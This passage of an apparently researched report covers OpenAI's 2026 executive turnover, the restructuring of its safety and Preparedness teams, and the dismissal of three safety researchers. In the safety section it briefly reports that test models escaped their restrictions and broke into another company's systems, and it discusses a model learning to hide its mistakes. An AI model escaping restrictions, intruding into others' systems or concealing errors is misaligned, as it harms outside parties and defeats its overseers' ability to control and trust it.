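The division missed several of its targets. OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It had about 900 million in February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). Bloomberg (2026), summarizing the same report, wrote that OpenAI still had trouble keeping subscribers and missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 as Anthropic gained customers in coding and business software. The Decoder added that total first-quarter revenue fell short of OpenAI's internal goal.

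These figures came from unnamed people. Altman and Friar called the Journal's claims "ridiculous" in a statement to Reuters. That word alone does not show whether they were disputing the missed targets or the Journal's account of Friar warning colleagues about how OpenAI would pay for future computing contracts. The missed user target is better supported than the other shortfall, because The Information had separately reported slower user growth and the figure of "more than 900 million" that The Next Web gave in May was still below the goal for the previous December.

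OpenAI had missed an ambitious target, but ChatGPT's audience had not shrunk, and at 900 million it was still enormous. The more serious problem was that ChatGPT's growth had slowed just as business customers were turning to Anthropic. This mattered because ChatGPT's subscriptions and advertising depend on a large audience, and business sales were supposed to be the next source of growth.

It is harder to judge how far Simo was responsible. All the first-quarter misses happened while she ran both products and sales. But she had been in the job for less than five months when OpenAI missed its user target, and she never controlled research or computing capacity, which largely determined how good the products could be. In August, *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that annualized revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter,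 to more than $40 billion, after the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI priced that model well below Anthropic's Fable 5. The recovery, too, therefore owed a lot to research, which produced the new model, and also to the low price, a business decision made after Simo had gone on leave. It began too soon after July 9 for the division of her duties to have contributed much.

### Which powers moved in May and which in July

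The table compares the arrangement during Simo's leave with those that followed the May memo and her resignation.

| Area | Early May | After May 15 | After July 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product strategy | Brockman, during Simo's leave | Brockman, officially | Brockman |
| Engineering for ChatGPT and Codex | Separate teams | Sottiaux | Sottiaux |
| Consumer products | Turley, as head of ChatGPT | Alexander | Alexander |
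| Products for businesses | Zoph (probable) | Turley | Turley |
| Sales | Dresser, presumably under Altman | No reported change | Dresser, under Brockman |
| Other business operations | Kwon, Friar and Dresser, during Simo's leave | No reported change | Mainly Kwon and Friar |
| Simo's position | On leave | On leave, return expected | Part-time adviser |

In May, Brockman gained the power to decide how OpenAI organized its product teams and who led them. He had run those teams since April, but an acting head would not normally abolish units or move the person in charge of the company's main product. The changes reported that month were all on the product side and left sales and business operations as they had been since April.

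The July change brought sales under Brockman. It also ended any expectation that Simo would take product back, which had been the only real limit on the authority he received in May. No successor to her title was reported when she resigned, so OpenAI's lack of a single executive over finance, product and sales was no longer temporary.

Brockman's job after July was therefore different from Simo's. He did not take over her responsibility for finance or for all of the company's business operations, but he ran the data center program, which had never been part of her job. He also had ten years' seniority and a close relationship with Altman. When the board fired Altman in 2023, Brockman resigned within hours. Field thought this loyalty was a large part of why Altman trusted him with so much in 2026.

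Brockman now ran the products that used much of OpenAI's computing power and oversaw the program that supplied it, which gave him influence over a long-running argument inside the company about how to divide that power. According to Field, researchers sometimes complained that they did not get enough, while the product side wanted all of it. Brockman could settle such disputes faster than two executives with separate interests, but research leaders had some reason to wonder whether he would be neutral.

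The Next Web asked in May whether one person could do both jobs and suggested that the board had "implicitly answered" by giving them to him, but it cited no board decision. According to the reports, the May changes came from Brockman's memo and the July changes from Simo's letter. Neither document is evidence that the directors voted on who would run OpenAI's products.

The new duties changed how Brockman spent his time. At a meeting with reporters in July, he said that in the previous year he had been "very focused" on computing and on developing models, and that his attention had now moved to what he called the "compute-powered economy". In August, a source told Axios that he was meeting more customers and more teams within the company than ever before (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). The Information's organization chart, last updated on July 16, shows him reporting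 to Altman and includes a note that he "spends most of his time writing code", but that note was probably left over from an earlier version.

### A planned succession or an improvised one

The product reorganization was planned. OpenAI had chosen the superapp and put Brockman in charge of the overhaul in March, before anyone announced a leave, and in May it reorganized its teams around the same idea. The company said Simo had helped design the new structure. OpenAI would probably have merged ChatGPT and Codex in some form even if she had stayed healthy.

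The evidence that OpenAI planned for Brockman to replace Simo is much weaker. In April Simo expected to be away for several weeks, and in May the company still said she was coming back. If OpenAI had already chosen a successor, it would have had little reason to make Dresser report to Simo in April and then move Dresser again in July. When Simo resigned, OpenAI did not give her job to any one person. Quartz (2026) wrote that her exit left Altman with "a significant succession challenge".

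Parekh reads the pattern differently, as "a deliberate re-planting of responsibilities" that turned a research laboratory with famous executives into a company with one operator. In August, an unnamed source gave Axios a harsher account, calling that summer's departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Both judgments came after Lightcap's and Dresser's exits had been announced, when it was easier to see the changes as planned. The source's account also fits Simo poorly. Axios counted her among the departures but attributed her leave to her health and reported that she remained an adviser.

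Field's explanation fits the sequence of events better. She said Brockman had no "master plan", but each departure left a gap that he was able to fill. He also made active use of his temporary position, reorganizing the product teams within six weeks. By the time Simo resigned, he was the only executive who already ran most of what she had been hired to run. Altman could still have chosen someone else to supervise sales, or kept Dresser reporting to him. But he had handed those duties to Simo less than a year earlier to free his time for research and computing, and taking them back would have undone that.

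## July to November 2026: the safety teams are reorganized

OpenAI dissolved three teams working on the risks of advanced AI between May 2024 and early 2026. The superalignment team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, according to Lawfare. It ended in May 2024, when its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The AGI readiness team, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI, ended that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left and OpenAI moved its staff elsewhere (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI created the mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission and disbanded it in about February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had gone to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would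 become "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

These teams mostly did research or gave advice. The changes that began in July 2026 affected the people who test models and build safeguards before release.

### Safety moves under a research executive

Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety teams in March. On July 10, the day after Simo resigned, WIRED reported that the teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research and became vice president of research and safety. Glaese reports to Chen, the chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* added that Glaese's post was new and that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke.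 Chen announced the new reporting line in a staff memo, so the safety teams may already have been part of the research organization.

Chen's main reason was speed. He wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). He told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

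Chen accepted the faster schedule and looked for a way to help safety work keep up. A safety chief outside the research organization might have argued for a slower one. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a critical commentary, singled out Chen's remark about faster training and argued that the new chain of command mattered more than the number of safety leaders who had left.

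Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. He left after the reorganization, but it is unclear whether he left because of it.

Three other people with senior experience in safety or ethics left that summer. Achiam resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives, probably Achiam, left on July 24. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at the company, also left in July. In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

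These exits alone are weak evidence of a dispute over safety. People leave senior jobs for many reasons, and Achiam had already lost a team in February. But the company lost a lot of experience in a few weeks, while it was still reassigning responsibilities. In mid-August, Axios cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through their own messy reorganization.

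### What happened to the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Its results fed into the company's Preparedness Framework, which has two risk levels, High and Critical. The version OpenAI published in April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, its newest model in July, as High for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

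The team had changed leaders often. OpenAI reassigned the first, Aleksander Mądry, in 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee as saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 but had stepped down by April 2025 to become, in his words, an intern. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.

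On August 15 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. People familiar with the matter said senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, according to *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (龙玥, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report. Scandinaro had moved to studying the safety of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or train other models. The reorganization came soon after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restrictions and broken into another company's systems.

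One person who spoke to the Financial Times found the safety departures somewhat worrying and felt it was urgent to get the work right. Another described a fear among staff that they were not ready.

OpenAI disputed the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget apologized for its original article and wrote that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web kept the original text of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and added a note above it with OpenAI's denial. It also wrote in the note that the Financial Times had not withdrawn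 its report and that nobody disputed the division of the work by subject.

According to both accounts, Scandinaro no longer held the job and different people were responsible for different dangers. The dispute over the word "disbanded" is about whether those people and their staff still formed one team. OpenAI knows its own structure best, but it also had a reason to avoid seeming to have dissolved a catastrophic-risk team shortly before an IPO. Most likely the work continued without a single, full-time head. The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

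In OpenAI's reply, the spokesperson also called Jain "our head of safety", so Jain may by then have had the job permanently. Since self-improvement was one of the three subjects, Scandinaro may have been one of the leaders reporting to Jain.

### Who can delay a release

Under the April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, but the board's safety committee can stop a release. Agarwal chaired the group in 2025, according to Obsolete. It is unclear who chaired it after July 2026.

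So Heidecke and Scandinaro probably never had a veto, and Jain and Glaese probably don't have one either. Their influence comes from helping to decide which tests to run, how to interpret the results and how strongly to word a warning. The reorganization changed who handles that evidence before it reaches Altman.

| Responsibility | Start of July | Mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Heidecke | Jain |
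| Supervision of safety systems | Not confirmed | Glaese, under Chen |
| Alignment research | Glaese | Glaese |
| Assessment of catastrophic risks | Scandinaro | A leader for each subject, under Jain |
| Final decision on a release | Altman or someone he designates | No reported change |

If a tester found that a new model was dangerously good at hacking, the tester would tell the leader for cybersecurity, who would pass the warning up to Jain, then Glaese, then Chen. Chen is also responsible for producing new models, so a delay would set back his own work. He wouldn't necessarily suppress the warning, and he could act on it faster than an outside safety chief could, because he can order changes to the model. The advisory group offers another route, provided its members are willing to disagree with the research leadership.

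In early August, soon after the change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, according to The Next Web. OpenAI did not say who made the decision. The testing had probably started before the end of July, while Scandinaro still ran Preparedness, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the new arrangement works.

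The threshold is also open to interpretation. In July Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that if the summer's incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. When outsiders cannot tell what counts as Critical, the judgment of the people who apply the threshold matters more, and so does whom they report to.

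### The argument over embedded and independent teams

Brockman publicly defended bringing safety closer to research, although the safety teams answer to Chen, not him. According to 龙玥's summary of the Financial Times report, he said that OpenAI's technical progress required stronger safeguards and that the company had therefore integrated research, safety and security more deeply into model development.

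Brockman gave more detail in September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI treated its standards for safety, security, alignment and capability as requirements and wanted to improve all four together. He thought safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". If so, OpenAI can't finish a powerful model without solving its safety problems, and the people solving them need to work alongside those who train it. Brockman also said that much of the computing power behind Astra, the model OpenAI released that month, had gone into safety and alignment.

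A good technical argument supports this approach. If a model learns during training to hide its mistakes, a safety researcher on the training team may notice early and change the training. A separate team that receives the finished model shortly before launch can recommend filters, limits on use or a delay, but may be too late to fix the cause. The Next Web pointed out that central risk teams can also become a place where "warnings go to be filed rather than acted on". It added that many security departments had moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

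Critics worry mainly about incentives. Embedded safety researchers share managers and deadlines with the people whose models they assess. A separate team can choose its own tests, compare dangers across all of the company's models, and put an unwelcome conclusion in writing without the approval of the people it concerns. A separate team is also easier to hold accountable. The Next Web argued that regulators, reporters and staff could point to the old Preparedness team after a bad decision. OpenAI partly answered this in its reply by naming Jain, but Jain also ran the rest of safety systems, while Scandinaro had been responsible only for catastrophic risk.

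Platformer's 2024 article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. The companies hired idealistic people to build safeguards, then later broke up their teams and declared the work to be everyone's responsibility. The risk is that no one is then mainly responsible for it. According to OpenAI's August statement, each major danger still had a named subject leader, at least inside the company, which gives some protection against this.

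OpenAI's history shows that a separate team can also be weak. Superalignment had a co-founder as one of its leaders and a public promise of computing power. Yet Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Altman and Brockman answered that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Brundage, whose AGI readiness team was also separate, cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

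In August 2024, when OpenAI still had both its AGI readiness and Preparedness teams, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were being "increasingly marginalized". Having their own teams had not given safety staff the influence he thought they needed.

Altman's attitude probably matters at least as much as the organization chart, since he makes the final decision under either arrangement. In a 2026 New Yorker profile, he attributed the loss of safety researchers to his "vibes" being a poor match for much of the traditional AI safety field, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark suggests that safety staff could not count on his sympathy in a disagreement with research or product leaders, which strengthens the case for giving them a route to the board that doesn't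 depend on their managers. He was talking about a style of thinking about safety, though, and the remark doesn't show that he would ignore a specific warning.

### The firing of three safety researchers

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and had broken the trust its work required. Citing unnamed sources, the Journal later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

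The three replied in a letter that they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and made public. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report from October 9, summarized the letter and their separate posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said that "talking to METR" was part of his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the summer's incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

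Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

OpenAI rejected this on October 9. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It did not describe the information or explain what was wrong with how the researchers had handled it.

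Both sides could be partly right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have passed on something he was not allowed to share. Balesni's editing suggests he was thinking about confidentiality but doesn't show whether he followed the company's procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. This fits the researchers' suspicion, but many safety researchers post about their field, so the posts are not evidence of OpenAI's motive.

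Achiam, who had left the company by then, pointed out that the main gap in OpenAI's account was what kind of information was involved. In a post that the Chinese outlet 爱范儿 translated in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Achiam wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information was crucial to judging whether a step as serious as dismissal was justified. Details of how OpenAI trains a model would be a much stronger reason for dismissal than evidence about a safety failure that METR had come to investigate.

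The three researchers feared that the firings, and the way OpenAI talked about them, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. The effect on outside evaluation may be just as important. METR's staff do not answer to Chen, so their reviews can provide some of the independence that an embedded safety team lacks. But METR depends on OpenAI's employees for much of what it learns. An employee who has read only the company's public statements can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may say less. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company.

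### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained why he had chosen to resign in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, two days after the news of the firings. He wrote about how the company worked in general. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), TechCrunch had reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

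Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company".

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He agreed that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but argued that the method guarantees occasional failures, and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". Trial and error works well when mistakes are small and easy to correct, but it is much riskier when a single mistake can do serious damage before anyone fixes it.

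Robinson wanted the kind of care people expect at a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought new rules or laws would not be enough by themselves, because the underlying problem was a culture of rushing from one launch to the next. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

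Defenders of iterative deployment usually argue that real users find problems that laboratory tests miss, and that society adapts better to gradual change than to one sudden release. Robinson's argument against this approach is strongest for dangers such as cyberattacks, which may harm people who never agreed to use the product. OpenAI had also shown it could slow down, as it did in August. The News International reported that the company was pausing training when the essay came out. Pausing after a problem appears still fits Robinson's description of the company, since he was asking for more care beforehand.

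爱范儿 reported that some readers online objected that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Robinson's finances might affect how much courage his resignation took, but they don't affect whether his argument is correct.

Robinson's criticism that the pace of releases was part of the problem applies to both embedded and independent safety teams. If safety staff have too little time between launches, a new manager won't give them more unless that manager can change the schedule. Chen had also written in July that release cycles had become much shorter, but he concluded that safety and research should work more closely together.

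### Cybersecurity and the dispute over caution

OpenAI's leaders were also discussing how cautious to be. In September, Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that the "idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026). Pachocki thought the world would need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents, and said this would be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment. But Pachocki wrote that the need for defenses must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

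Brockman put more emphasis on the drawbacks of holding models back. He told Stratechery that the instinct to restrict access to models with strong hacking abilities had left defenders with less time. In his view, companies have limited time to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar tools, so defenders should have access first. He also said OpenAI should control the pace of development and keep raising its safety standards.

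In November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* connected Brockman's push into cybersecurity with a coming confrontation over safety. The September statements suggest that one likely subject is how soon OpenAI should release models that can break into computer systems, and to whom. Selling such models to defenders could make many organizations safer, but it would also give OpenAI a commercial reason to release the abilities it classifies as most dangerous under its own framework. Pachocki and Brockman both wanted to help defenders and both spoke of restraint, so their public statements do not show a disagreement between them.

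## August 2026: Brad Lightcap and Denise Dresser leave and a new sales chief arrives

On August 11, Lightcap announced that he was leaving OpenAI after eight years. Two days later, OpenAI said that Dresser was also leaving, about eight months after she joined, and that Dali Rajic of the security company Wiz would replace her as chief revenue officer. Brockman had supervised sales for five weeks when OpenAI announced the change. Rajic started on August 24.

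Reports differ slightly on the dates. Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap*, published in India, is dated August 12 because of the time difference. Other outlets reported the departures as if they had happened when they were announced. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported on August 13 that Lightcap had left that week, but according to Forlini, he planned to stay for a few more weeks. Dresser also stayed on for a transition period.

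### How OpenAI sells to businesses

Haranas (2026) writes in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* that, besides its standard products, OpenAI offers large customers custom models and agents that sit on top of their existing systems.

Dresser ran a commercial organization of roughly 1,200 people. Kaylin Voss, who led sales in the Americas, said in a July interview that her team grouped customers by industry, such as retail, telecommunications and manufacturing. The team focused on cybersecurity, getting customers to use the products more widely, and showing them the return on their spending (Forlini, 2026, *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?*).

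OpenAI also wanted other companies to help sell its products. It formed partnerships with Amazon Web Services, Dell and Nvidia, and hired the head of Google Cloud's partner programs. In June it launched the OpenAI Partner Network with a $150 million investment (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). Partners often have customers and technical staff that a young company lacks, but selling through them makes it harder for the company to know its customers directly.

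Anthropic had moved ahead in this market largely through Claude Code, its coding agent. Coding tools are a good first product to sell to a large company, because programmers use AI heavily and their managers can see fairly quickly whether it helps. By late May, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, according to a news brief published with The Information's *OpenAI’s Revenue Chief Barnstorms for Business Customers*. That total covers all customers, not only businesses.

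OpenAI's business sales were growing quickly when Dresser left. Annualized revenue from business customers rose 32% in July alone, mostly because of large companies, according to DealBook figures cited by Axios. OpenAI had expected businesses to provide half of its revenue by the end of the year, but on August 24 Forlini cited a CNBC report that they already brought in more than consumers did.

Yet The Verge wrote in late August that OpenAI "continues to cede ground to Anthropic in the enterprise". OpenAI could grow by 32% in a month and still lose ground if Anthropic grew faster. A larger share of revenue from businesses doesn't show that OpenAI is keeping up either, since slow consumer growth would also raise that share.

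### The leaders of enterprise sales

OpenAI changed the leadership of its enterprise business several times while trying to catch up. The table shows who was responsible for what in 2026.

| Executive | Responsibility for business customers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Lightcap | Commercial functions, as chief operating officer | January to April |
| Barret Zoph | The push to sell to businesses | January to June |
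| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer, with all commercial teams from April | January to August |
| Nick Turley | Products for businesses | From May |
| Greg Brockman | Supervision of the revenue organization | From July |
| Dali Rajic | Chief revenue officer | From August |

Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s new revenue chief has a simple mission* that the chief revenue officer's position had been "in flux for, well, years". However, Dresser was OpenAI's first revenue chief, according to the Associated Press' *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI’s first revenue chief* (2025). Before her, responsibility for sales had moved around under other titles.

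Zoph was an unusual choice for a commercial job because he had researched language models at Google and then managed OpenAI's post-training team, which adjusts how a model behaves after its initial training. Accounts differ on how he came to return to OpenAI in January. Murati told staff at Thinking Machines Lab that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to a Core Memory report cited by Fortune (2026). Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on a Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that she fired him two days later.

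Field (2026) reported on June 19, in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, that Zoph had left. OpenAI confirmed this. Zoph posted a goodbye message to colleagues but did not immediately answer Field's questions. It is unclear whether he resigned or OpenAI asked him to go.

Zoph's job had probably shrunk by then. Dresser had taken charge of all commercial teams in April, and Turley had taken over products for businesses in May, which left little of what Simo had given Zoph in January. In August Google hired him as a vice president of research, and he returned to the kind of work he had done before OpenAI put him in charge of selling to businesses. A Google spokesperson said the company wanted his experience in reinforcement learning and post-training for its Gemini models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026).

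### Lightcap's departure

Lightcap announced his departure to OpenAI's staff and then on X. He wrote that he was leaving to "start something new" and that the world would need to get "a few important new things" right as AI advanced. He did not describe the new venture, but said he was "not going far".

Lightcap joined OpenAI in 2018 after working with Altman at the startup investment firm Y Combinator. He was chief financial officer until 2022 and then chief operating officer. By his own account, he created the company's first finance, legal, human resources, corporate security, sales and partnership teams.

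OpenAI did not expect Lightcap's exit to cause much disruption because he had worked on special projects since April and no longer managed large teams, according to a Reuters report cited by Open Magazine. But 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the year's departures, reported in July that he was leading the new joint venture for business customers. It is unclear who took over that role.

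Lightcap said that in the past few months he had started thinking about problems outside OpenAI. That fits the timing of his move out of the chief operating officer's job, but it doesn't show whether the smaller role made him restless or whether he wanted it because he was already restless. The main suggestion that OpenAI was glad to see him go comes from the unnamed source who told Axios that the summer's departures were an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. The source was describing the departures as a group, and the claim is hard to test for Lightcap because he had not run sales or operations for four months.

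Money may also have made it easier to leave. OpenAI had recently completed a tender offer, an organized purchase of employees' shares while a company is still private. The offer was worth $7 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief*. Two former employees told Forlini that many people, including some outside the leadership, had made around $10 million. Forlini thought Lightcap had probably made much more but had no figure for him. The offer is less likely to have influenced Dresser, who had been earning shares for only eight months.

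### Two accounts of Dresser's exit

Dresser presented her departure as her own choice. In a LinkedIn post on August 13, quoted by Axios, she wrote that she had made "the difficult decision to leave OpenAI" in the coming weeks and do something else. She also wrote that she would be "cheering this remarkable team on", according to Outlook Business.

OpenAI's announcement the same day (2026) also said that Dresser was leaving "to pursue other opportunities". It credited her with building the team and strengthening relationships with major customers. Brockman said in the post that she had led the revenue organization "through a formative period" and "worked tirelessly". He said Rajic would turn what the company had learned into "repeatable execution". The Next Web pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Dresser explained why she was leaving.

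Reporters soon heard a different version. On August 26 Garfinkle wrote that Forlini's sources at Fortune suggested OpenAI had decided to let Dresser go and take the position in a different direction. In November The Information reported that Brockman had called Dresser in August with "a tough message" that her time at the company was ending.

The reported version is more likely true. Two news organizations arrived at it separately, although they may have spoken to some of the same people. OpenAI also had a successor ready on the day it announced Dresser's exit. The investor Josh Kushner had introduced Rajic to the company, according to CNBC, and a source told Forlini that Brockman then decided to hire him. A company can line up a successor after an executive resigns privately, so the timing isn't proof. But when Fortune asked about the turnover, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company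 had selected Rajic to lead the next phase of growth and that its leadership turnover was similar to that of other fast-growing companies. Forlini does not report the spokesperson saying that Dresser had resigned. Dresser did not respond to Fortune.

The public statements could be true. Executives who lose their jobs often agree on the wording of the announcement, and Dresser may have had some choice about when or how to leave. The phrase "pursue other opportunities" doesn't indicate who first raised her departure. Her reference to a "difficult decision" is harder to reconcile with Brockman's call.

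It is less clear why Brockman wanted a change. The source who complained of underperforming leaders offers one explanation, but the sales figures do little to support it. Axios wrote that Dresser had helped OpenAI catch up with its competitors while filling in for both Lightcap and Simo. OpenAI had also made her a public face of its business sales, and she was the main presenter at a recent enterprise AI event, where she interviewed Altman on stage. But some of July's growth came from GPT-5.6's release and low price, which she wasn't responsible for, so the figures aren't strong evidence of her skill either.

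A better explanation is that Brockman wanted to choose his own sales leader. Axios reported that he was building a team of leaders around himself, and that in the same week he promoted Joy Jiao, who had been at OpenAI since 2022, to head of life sciences. Simo was Dresser's boss when OpenAI expanded Dresser's job in April. Brockman became Dresser's boss in July and replaced her in August, which left him little time to judge how well she worked under him.

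### Rajic's sales method

Rajic, who was 53, had spent most of his career selling technical products to large companies. He led sales at AppDynamics, which makes software for monitoring other software, and helped prepare it for an IPO in 2017. Cisco bought it for $3.7 billion the day before the planned listing. He then worked at two security companies, Zscaler and Wiz, and was president and chief operating officer of Wiz when Google bought it for $32 billion. His experience preparing a sales team for an IPO was useful to OpenAI, which expected to go public in 2027.

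Rajic follows a sales method called MEDDPICC, which three people at the software company PTC devised in 1996. The letters stand for metrics, economic buyer, decision criteria, decision process, paper process, identify pain, champion and competition. For each possible deal, the salesperson has to find out how the customer will measure the benefit, who controls the money, how the customer will choose and approve a product, and what problem it wants to solve. The salesperson also needs a supporter inside the customer's company and should know which rivals are bidding.

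For example, suppose a bank's head of engineering loves Codex, but the seller has never spoken to whoever approves the budget. Under MEDDPICC, a manager would notice that gap and give the deal a lower chance of closing than an optimistic salesperson might. Across thousands of deals, this should make sales forecasts more accurate.

Former colleagues told Forlini that he also judges salespeople early, tracking measures such as how many first meetings and product demonstrations a new employee arranges. One former colleague said that if someone is falling short, "you don't hesitate, you move them out of the business." The same person said investors would be looking for predictable revenue before the IPO.

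The move from Dresser to Rajic was probably less of a shift from improvised to systematic selling than Brockman's talk of "repeatable execution" suggests. A former employee told Forlini that Dresser had pushed for reliable, detailed reporting, though another source described her as constantly traveling to meet customers, "almost like the most senior salesperson". OpenAI said Rajic would also travel a lot.

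The method is also of limited use at a company like OpenAI because it works best for predicting whether a customer will sign a contract. Developers who pay by usage can spend far more or far less a month later without signing anything, and a better model from Anthropic could lead them to cut their spending even if OpenAI's salespeople had done their work well.

### A new sales team

Before Rajic started work, OpenAI had decided to change more than one executive. Its August 13 announcement included a partnership with Chad Peets and RPT Partners, who recruit sales leaders. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI was unhappy with its sales organization, because companies that are satisfied with their own "do not hire people to rebuild it". The departures that followed make that reading more convincing, though a fast-growing company might also hire recruiters just to expand.

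Voss resigned about a week after the announcement and five months after joining, according to a source in The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. She had been chief revenue officer of Slack, which Dresser used to run, and went back to Slack's owner, Salesforce. Peter Doolan, a former chief customer officer of Slack who had joined OpenAI in April, also accepted an offer to return to Salesforce, according to 财联社's *OpenAI第二位销售高管将重返Salesforce* (2026), published on August 26. Both had followed much the same path as Dresser, so they may have left because she did rather than because of anything Rajic had done. He had been in the job for two days when the news about Doolan appeared.

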